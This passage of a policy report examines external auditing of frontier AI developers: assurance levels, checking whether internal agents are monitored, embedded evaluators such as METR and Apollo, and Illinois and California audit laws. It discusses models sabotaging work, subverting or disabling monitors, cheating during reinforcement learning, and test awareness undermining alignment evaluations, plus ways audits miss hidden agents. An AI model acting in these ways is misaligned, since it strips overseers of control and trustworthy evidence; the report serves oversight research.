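The Forum and Brundage and colleagues differ most on who decides what the assessor sees. The Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary", and describes developers engaging them at the times and depths most likely to produce useful test signals. At AAL-3, by contrast, the auditor could examine any system, process or decision. Minimum access suits a narrow technical test, where everyone knows in advance what the tester needs, but not an audit, where the auditor often learns what to ask for only after seeing something odd. The Forum says its report does not cover broader AI auditing, so this is a reason not to use its access rule for audits rather than an error in the report.

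More access does not make every conclusion more certain. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of Brundage's co-authors, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance at each step. An audit of a whole company includes all of these sources. It can better answer the question people care about, but its individual measurements may be noisier than those from a narrow test of one model.

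### Checking one claim at two levels

Suppose a developer claims that "all internal agents with tool access are monitored". This is a realistic claim to audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, lists monitoring internal agents as one of three areas that outside assessors should cover first.

The auditor must first establish what the terms in the claim mean. "Monitored" might mean that software keeps a log, that software raises alarms, or that a person responds to them. An "agent" might or might not include a script that an engineer wrote last week to run a model in a loop. Suppose the auditor and the developer agree that an agent is any program through which a model can run commands or call other services, and that monitoring means live software that sends alarms to a named team. A single agent without such monitoring would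 then refute the claim.

At AAL-1 the auditor examines one system, perhaps the company's main coding agent. The auditor reads the monitoring policy, obtains a written statement that it applies to every agent, and interviews the head of the monitoring team. The auditor might also ask staff to have the agent attempt something harmless but forbidden. The claim that every agent is monitored is false if this test raises no alarm, if the policy exempts research agents, or if another document mentions an agent in current use that has no monitor.

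If the auditor finds nothing of the kind, it can report that the coding agent's monitor worked when tested and that the documents did not contradict the claim. It still relies on the company's statement for the word "all". The Frontier Model Forum describes the same limit in reviews of safety documents, which show a system's intended design but not how it operates.

At AAL-2 the auditor has months, computing records, samples of logs, a history of incidents and access to staff in several departments. The auditor could pick 60 agents from the monitoring team's list and check that each one sends alarms. This test could expose a broken monitor, but it would miss any agent that the team does not know about, because that agent would not be on the list.

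The auditor therefore needs a list that somebody else made for another purpose. Computing records, for example, show which programs have been running models, and security staff know which programs hold passwords for internal tools. The auditor can take agents from these sources and look for each one in the monitoring system. Any agent missing from that system refutes the claim.

The size of the sample matters too. If the records list 400 agents and eight have no monitor, an auditor who picks 60 at random has about a 27% chance of missing all eight. If the auditor can instead match all 400 entries by computer, that risk disappears, although the records may still be incomplete.

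Interviews and incident reports can help the auditor find what the records omit. The auditor could ask engineers how they start a new agent and whether anything prevents them from running it before the monitoring is on. If an incident report shows that the monitoring team learned of an agent's misbehaviour from a colleague rather than an alarm, the auditor should find out why.

If every check comes out well, the auditor can conclude that every agent in the computing and password records from March to June was sending alarms. This is much stronger than the AAL-1 conclusion but narrower than the company's claim. The checks would miss an agent on a machine outside those records, or one that somebody had deliberately hidden.

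### Why the upper levels are out of reach

Brundage and colleagues hold that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The hidden agent illustrates their main reason, which they call completeness. To reach these levels, an auditor must be confident that nothing important is missing, and in AI a small act can have large consequences. For example, someone could switch off a safety feature or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

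One remedy is to account for all of a company's computing power, so that it could not hide a large training run. Methods for proving how a company used its chips are still under development, and they would be better at finding a training run than a single unmonitored agent, which uses far less computing power. Brundage and colleagues also suggest rewarding whistleblowers, which may be a more promising way to find a small hidden system.

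Confidentiality is another obstacle. The records that would convince a sceptical outsider are often the ones a company most needs to protect, a problem familiar from arms control. Cryptographers can sometimes prove a statement about a private system without revealing anything else about it, but these proofs require too much computation to be practical at scale. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tested software that lets each side keep its secrets from the other during an evaluation, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

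The upper levels also require continuous monitoring, because a conclusion may become false within days. The auditor would need a reliable signal whenever a relevant part of the company's systems changed, and the company would need to know that the signal revealed no other information.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They asked the leading companies to start pilots. That month, Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that his institute planned pilot audits. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators at the time had also not yet piloted deep, white-box access to a closed model.

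Some of what AAL-3 requires needs no new technology. A developer could already let an auditor interview anyone or sit in on release decisions. Brundage and colleagues call embedding auditors in the company a "low-tech" route to continuous monitoring. By September, the heads of several frontier companies had committed to hosting such assessors, and GovAI urged developers to begin at once. Employee-like access would meet part of AAL-3, which also requires that auditors have authority to examine anything of concern and be paid by someone other than the company they audit.

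### Conclusions that lapse

A developer may change its models, filters or tools every week, so an audit conclusion can be out of date before the auditor has finished writing it up. Brundage and colleagues propose that every conclusion state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the system is deployed, and which changes would require a new review. If one of those conditions no longer held, the conclusion would automatically be suspended or downgraded until someone had reviewed it.

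In the monitoring example, the auditor might state that the conclusion holds only while staff create all agents through one central platform and that platform switches the monitor on by default. If the company opens a second platform in July, the conclusion lapses, even if the new platform's monitoring is excellent, because nobody independent has checked it.

How often something is checked would depend on how fast it changes. An auditor might examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and again after a training run, a release or a serious incident. Software would monitor the settings that can change from hour to hour. Aviation offers a precedent for part of this, as an organisation must apply to amend its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

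It is hard to decide which changes should void the conclusion. If every adjustment to a filter did, the conclusion would lapse constantly and readers would stop paying attention. But the company could alter almost everything else while the conclusion still stood if only a new flagship model voided it. Financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as material, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on an equivalent for AI. At the lower levels, the auditor would also depend heavily on the company to report its own changes.

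It would be safer to let only favourable conclusions lapse automatically when the system changes, and to keep a non-conformity open until an auditor has verified that the company removed its cause. Suppose an auditor finds that staff routinely switched off the monitor on one model to make it run faster. If that finding lapsed when the company replaced the model, the company could clear its record with an ordinary product update, even though staff might well do the same with the new model.

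## What do outside evaluators inside the companies do?

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to that of its staff. One reason to have them is that an audit's conclusions can lapse within days, and an independent assessor who is still on site can update them more easily. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason. Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final checkpoint, the last saved version before release. By then the company may have used the model internally for a long time, and many of the risks depend on monitors and procedures that a tester of the finished model never sees. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the work itself, but the argument is sound, since testing the public product cannot reveal an unmonitored agent inside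 the company.

In his September essay, Amodei gave embedded evaluators three jobs: verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match him. The two companies have since made very different arrangements.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues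 who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network) are off limits to METR. UA.News, summarising a TechCrunch report, instead lists them among the things Anthropic may ask METR to remove before publication. If UA.News is right, METR could take the architecture into account in its assessment even without describing it. Excluding privileged material could also be a real loss after an incident, because the company's frankest account of what went wrong may be privileged if its lawyers run the internal inquiry.

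Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. For example, if METR found that a monitor misses a certain type of agent and Anthropic required it to redact the description of that type, METR could still report that the monitor has a gap and that it considers the redaction unjustified. But readers might not learn how large the gap is.

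Anthropic is developing a three-tier system for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the third also get employee-like access, with publication rights similar to the second tier's. METR is so far the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

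It is reasonable to start an unfamiliar firm on a narrow task. But a firm that hopes to move up a tier has a reason to make its first report agreeable to Anthropic, which can also block the report's publication at the starting tier.

These terms followed a dispute. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings without it. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. Meanwhile, more than 200 researchers had signed a public letter from evaluators asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. One of Reuters' sources said that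 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic's first announced partner was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture while maintaining that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a very critical report could be awkward for its other work.

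### Four narrower engagements at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Assessors can receive unreleased checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, but each engagement starts from a narrow, agreed scope.

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess:

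- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not redact something merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

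Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if the company formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation or logs that confirm the account. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

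METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, which can also teach it to cheat. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its post that this is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on a second, broader study of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

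Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A second assessment of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would cover how OpenAI uses test results in release decisions. Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models during training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

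None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi notes, although that was the first job on Amodei's list. Assessors also have no access to the company's Slack messages. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who recently left OpenAI, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. By Balesni's account, colleagues had no good answer when asked why this was necessary after Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and wider access may follow, but the company has not yet given assessors what Altman promised.

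Apollo's terms are still better than those OpenAI offered a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) stated that the company reviewed and approved assessors' publications. An excerpt from its contracts classed even the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Under those terms, OpenAI could have blocked an entire report, whereas it now has to justify each redaction to Apollo on grounds of confidentiality.

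### Google, Meta and xAI

The accounts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements mention no embedded evaluators at Google, Meta or xAI. Google and Meta took part in an earlier pilot with Anthropic and OpenAI. The four developers let METR test internal models, read the models' written-out reasoning and review non-public evidence, according to METR's summary, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but had no editorial control over its text. METR cautions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

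There is even less to report for xAI. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists it among the companies that have provided access and tokens, which are credits for using a model. These let evaluators test a model, but they give far less access than working inside the company would.

### What METR's reviews have found

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of these reports, beginning with a pilot report on sabotage, the danger of a model deliberately undermining the company's work. METR published its review of the pilot report in October 2025, after seeing evidence Anthropic had left out of the public version.

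In a post, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company team largely agreed with METR's review and an internal one. It saw many ways to improve the report and the safeguards, and listed some in an appendix. It did not accept every criticism, and published without waiting for the two sides to agree.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a sabotage report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to unredacted text. PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, a machine-written summary, lists two main disagreements. The model's awareness that it was being tested may have weakened the alignment tests, and some misbehaviour may have gone undetected. Both possibilities make the evidence less trustworthy, even if the risk is low.

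The May review was harsher. It covered the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research and development, the danger that AI takes over scientific and technical research. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used its models. METR (2026) found that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and earlier METR research in which people's answers to similar surveys were poorly calibrated. METR also thought that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before fully automating it.

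METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but objected that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. In an updated version of the review, METR (2026) expected changes to Anthropic's public text and promised a further review if the published changes materially affected its opinion. The criticism therefore seems to have led to revisions in the report, though these are weaker evidence that the company changed how it works.

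METR returned to automated research on 5 November with two reports. One reviewed the part of Anthropic's August Risk Report on that subject. The other was METR's own assessment of whether Anthropic's progress was speeding up and how much of any speedup was due to AI. It drew on employee interviews and on internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. METR's staff disagreed among themselves about some of this, and redactions limited how precisely they could explain the estimate.

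METR also read the private version of the August Risk Report, so it could check how Anthropic had described its position to the public. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version described the acceleration of research as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording accurately described the central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3, and nobody without access to the private report could have corrected that impression.

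Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis. He also said the project was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and had begun well before it. The project is therefore evidence of what deep access can yield, but it is not a first result from the six evaluators embedded in October.

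In November, METR took up one of the May criticisms by examining how much AI was accelerating research before AI could automate it. Neither Brinsa nor Scripps News reports whether Anthropic had fixed its staff survey. In an ISO audit, the second auditor would have started from the May findings and recorded which remained unresolved. Readers of METR's reviews can see roughly how the argument developed, but they would find it much harder to tell whether an old fault had come back.

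METR has also tested how companies monitor their internal agents. Its list of publications includes three-week exercises at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, the second with someone from Redwood Research. Both found previously unknown vulnerabilities. Repeating either exercise would be the simplest available way to test whether the company had fixed the underlying causes or only the specific vulnerabilities found.

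### Is METR independent enough?

A month before the October terms, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has close ties to the company, too few staff, and only authority that Anthropic could revoke.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

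METR's policies address the financial part of this worry better than the social part. Donors fund it, and it accepts no compensation for its assessments, although companies give it access and tokens. In August 2026 it announced that it had received around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, so it does not need Anthropic's money. But a reviewer may find it hard to accuse friends of carelessness, and disclosing the friendship only lets readers take that into account. Few people outside this small field know how to evaluate frontier models, so strict rules on friendship would exclude many qualified reviewers. A more practical rule would bar individuals from reviewing the work of people they are close to. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could serve a similar purpose.

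Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs supports Gyges on staffing. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he said that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their capacity keeping up with its documents. Mother Jones reported that METR and Redwood, in a short investigation at OpenAI over the summer, had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Six people could still do good work on a few well-chosen questions, but they could not support a claim that nothing important was missing.

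The concern that developers can revoke access is harder to answer, because even an honest evaluator can soften a report to protect future access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood have come close to confirming this. They stood by their summer findings, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

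Under its October terms, Anthropic can no longer block a report by METR, which removes one form of pressure. But the company does not have to keep METR on afterwards. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. If a company refused these, readers would at least know. A contract could go further by setting how long access lasts and requiring the company to explain publicly if it ended access early.

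### What happens after a finding?

Miranda Bogen, who founded the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). In a September paper, she and her co-authors also warn that companies may capture their assessors, and that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights.

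Companies have sometimes changed their practices in response to outside criticism. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked outsiders to review how it estimated the worst harm someone could do by retraining the models. It changed the process in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A later reviewer could use such a list to check whether the company had made the changes it said it had.

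But OpenAI chose to respond, and Bogen is concerned about what happens when a company would rather not. The embedded arrangements let METR and Apollo publish an unwelcome finding, after which customers, journalists or regulators may put pressure on the company. That pressure is unpredictable, and a finding could go unaddressed indefinitely if nobody takes an interest in it.

### An assessment without a certificate

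Embedded evaluators assess companies but don't certify them. METR used to warn people against assuming that it even assessed them. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said its early tests with Anthropic and OpenAI involved no formal arrangements or commitments on access. METR now has formal access, but companies still have no pass mark to meet.

In its May review, METR judged the risk very low but the supporting evidence inadequate. A certifier would instead have had to decide whether Anthropic met the standard. Anthropic might have passed if the standard required low risk, but if it required an adequate demonstration of low risk, the company would have failed and had a limited time to supply better evidence. METR could publish both judgments, which gave readers more information but set Anthropic no deadline.

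Apollo's four claims come closer to audit criteria, because evidence could show that one is false. If Apollo found that a model had tried to disable a monitor during internal use, it could report that the third claim was false. But OpenAI would still have no certificate that anyone could suspend, and its agreement with Apollo does not make a model's release depend on the result.

This freedom is useful because nobody yet knows enough to write good pass marks for many of these risks, and an evaluator who can investigate an odd log entry may find something that no checklist covers. But it also means that a company can receive the same criticism twice without any change in its formal standing.

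### How far the bank-examiner comparison holds

Amodei cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent, and Anthropic repeated the comparison when METR's team began working inside the company. The comparison describes the daily work fairly well. Like resident bank examiners, the team can read internal papers, talk to staff and observe decisions as they are made, instead of reconstructing them months later from polished records.

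The comparison is much weaker on authority. In the United States, bank examiners have a legal right to inspect the books and work for a public regulator that can order changes or impose penalties. A bank cannot choose friendlier examiners or dismiss the ones it has, whereas Anthropic chose METR, wrote the exclusions into the arrangement and can decline to renew it. Krell adds that large banks receive whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. Rotation makes examiners less likely to grow too close to the people they supervise, which is one of Gyges' worries about METR.

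METR can publish its findings and complain about redactions, whereas bank regulators generally keep examination reports confidential, partly because a bad one could start a run on the bank. Regulators don't need publicity because they have the power to act on a private report. METR lacks that power, so a redaction that hides how serious a finding is removes much of the pressure METR can put on Anthropic.

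## What do American laws and agreements require?

Embedded evaluators have only the authority that developers grant them, but American lawmakers began to change this in 2026. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California has set rules for auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. Six companies have also voluntarily agreed to an external audit under the White House accord.

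Neither state's legislation directly addresses what happens when a second audit finds the same failing as the first. The closest provision is a higher limit on fines in Illinois, which applies whether or not the two failings are the same.

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Both parties strongly supported it, and it passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) finds it very similar to the frontier AI laws of California and New York, with the prominent exception of its audit requirement. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the Trump administration strongly opposed any state law regulating AI developers.

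The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to be audited. These are companies that train, or begin to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning counts towards the computing total. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A repeat finding under Illinois law is therefore unlikely before 2029.

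The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which from January 2028 requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company handles ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of its model weights and the risks of using models internally. It concerns catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

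The same section requires developers to report on each new model and to regularly send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. It also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, most of what an auditor can test comes from the framework, which the developer writes. The Act does not require the auditor to test any model. A Massachusetts bill would go further by requiring independent evaluations of the models every four months, according to *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan.

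The required audit does not cover the Act's rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, because they are in other sections. An auditor would check whether the developer followed its own procedure for responding to a serious incident, but would not have to check whether it told the state within the 72 hours the Act allows. The omission is odd because late or missing incident reports are among the easier failings for an auditor to establish.

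### Who may audit, and what the report must contain

Illinois requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The state does not approve or register auditors. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but may not make the fee depend on the result. Illinois does not require developers to change auditors after some years, nor does it restrict an auditor's staff from going to work for the developer.

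The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Because frontier AI safety still lacks such standards, two auditors could satisfy the Act with work of very different depth. It does not set a minimum length for an audit or refer to any level of assurance.

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The right covers "materials" and does not explicitly include interviews. A developer that handed over every document but kept its engineers away from the auditor could therefore argue that it had complied, although the auditor could reply that accepted auditing practice includes interviews.

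The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". It must also describe and explain any material deviations, give the rationale for them, and include any recommendations for improving how the developer ensures compliance. A separate part assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff responsibility for them and enough authority to act. The auditor lists the people who worked on the audit and their conflicts of interest, and describes the methods used and the information reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report.

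Like the grades of non-conformity in an ISO audit, the word "material" helps separate serious problems from minor ones, but the Act does not define it for this purpose. Two auditors might disagree about whether one agent without a monitor is material. If the first auditor leaves it out and the second includes it a year later, the old problem will look new in the public record.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

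Even the two state offices are entitled only to the redacted report. This is a serious weakness, because the offices that enforce the Act may be unable to read the passage that explains how severe a deviation is. The Act does exempt any full copy they hold from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected the state to obtain full copies by other means, perhaps during litigation.

### What happens after a second failure in Illinois

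Suppose a developer promises in its framework that software will monitor every internal agent. In 2028 the auditor finds 30 agents without a monitor, reports a material deviation and recommends a central register of agents. The developer publishes the report and does nothing else. In 2029 the auditor again finds 30 unmonitored agents.

Under the Act, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million for the first violation or $3 million for each subsequent one.

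This higher limit is the only part of the Act that bears on a repeat finding, and it applies to any later violation, whether or not it repeats the earlier one. A developer that published a document late in 2028 and left agents unmonitored in 2029 would therefore face the same maximum as one that left agents unmonitored twice. It is also unclear whether a violation counts as the first if the attorney general never sued over it. If it does not, a developer could repeat a failing for years and still face only the $1 million limit when the state acted. The Act also does not specify whether 30 unmonitored agents count as one violation or 30, which could affect the total penalty more than anything else.

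A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The maximum penalty for a first violation is about what Brundage and colleagues expect one audit to cost at their second assurance level. Bad publicity may well deter developers more than the fine does.

The Act also does not require a developer to correct a deviation, find its cause or respond to the auditor's recommendations. The next auditor does not have to check the previous year's findings, but could ask for the earlier report, which the developer must still have, and would probably be entitled to see it. The legislature could make this check routine by requiring each audit report to give the current status of every deviation in the previous one.

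The developer could also avoid a second finding by rewriting its framework, for example by changing "every internal agent" to "internal agents that staff consider high-risk". The Act does not forbid this, but the developer would have to publish the new wording and a justification within 30 days. Publication is a real check because journalists and the attorney general could see that the company weakened its promise soon after breaking it.

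Illinois does not grant or withdraw a certificate based on an audit. From 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model there. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and does not depend on the outcome of an audit.

### California regulates the auditors

California already required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes them as two tiers, with compulsory registration for ordinary AI auditors under AB 1405 and a voluntary, more selective status under SB 813. Neither law adds a requirement that developers have anyone check whether they follow their frameworks.

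SB 813 creates independent verification organizations (IVOs), auditors that a state body, the Government Operations Agency, has designated as expert in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to submit their qualifications and their proposed metrics and methods. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. An IVO may charge market rates, but its fee may not depend on its conclusions.

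The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. The grounds it must consider are:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentation
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- poor documentation
- conduct that calls the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question
- lapses in cybersecurity

All of these are failings of the IVO. If an IVO finds the same fault at a developer in two successive audits, SB 813 provides no consequence for the developer. An IVO reports to the agency and the legislature every year on its own methods, funding and governance, but SB 813 does not require it to include what it found at its clients.

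Earlier drafts of the law, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), were closer to ordinary certification. They provided for private bodies that could certify AI models and decertify those that no longer met their requirements. At first, certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a presumption, which a plaintiff could rebut, that the developer had taken reasonable care. The enacted law does not provide for certifying models. If someone sues over harm, the fact that an audit was performed to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

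That clause could still give repeat findings some legal effect. An audit can help a developer limit its liability, as Mondaq's account emphasises, but the report can also establish what the developer knew. If two reports described the same unmonitored agents and one of those agents then damaged another firm's systems, the second report would make it hard for the developer to claim ignorance. California's attorney general has already sued OpenAI over attacks by its agents, so such a dispute is easy to imagine. The effect would depend on someone suffering harm, suing and obtaining the reports.

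### Registration and the auditor's report

AB 1405 concerns auditors who check the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit in California without registering. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applicants must give the state their procedures, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about the reliability of their methods. Registration is not an endorsement by the state.

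The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors may not review their own work, so a firm that designed a developer's monitoring system cannot later audit that system. Individuals may not negotiate for a job with the developer while auditing it. Former employees of the developer who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before joining the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final text lets them start work there as soon as the audit ends, so auditors who hope for a job with the developer have a reason to be lenient.

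Each report must cover the audit's scope, results and evidence, and state whether the developer followed its internal safety standards within that scope. For each deficiency, the auditor describes measures that "would reasonably address the deficiency, if appropriate". The report must also list the audit's limitations, including gaps in access, so it will show if the developer refused access.

AB 1405 requires the auditor to give this report only to the developer. The auditor must keep the records for ten years, so there will be material for comparing two audits. The law does not require the developer to carry out the suggested measures, and it has no rule for what happens if a second audit finds the same deficiency. It is more specific about auditors' own violations. Auditors receive written notice and a reasonable chance to correct or contest a violation before the state removes them from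 the registry.

The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they comply with their profession's own standards, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplication, but it may favour accounting firms over small technical groups, which have no professional body to vouch for them and may know more about the models.

### The executive order and the November proposals

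On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward. *Executive Order N-9-26* (California Governor's Office, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027, instead of 1 January 2028, to publish the criteria and procedures for IVOs. The agency must set up the auditor registry and begin issuing registration numbers by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. The order does not mention AB 1405's ban on unregistered auditors, which still starts in 2029, so registration will be voluntary for about a year.

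Newsom also asked for advice on stronger laws, including whether large developers should have to host IVOs on site. The agency's 16 November report recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards, and that developers undergo independent testing from training through deployment, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. Giving regulators those findings would correct the main weakness in the Illinois rules on who sees the report.

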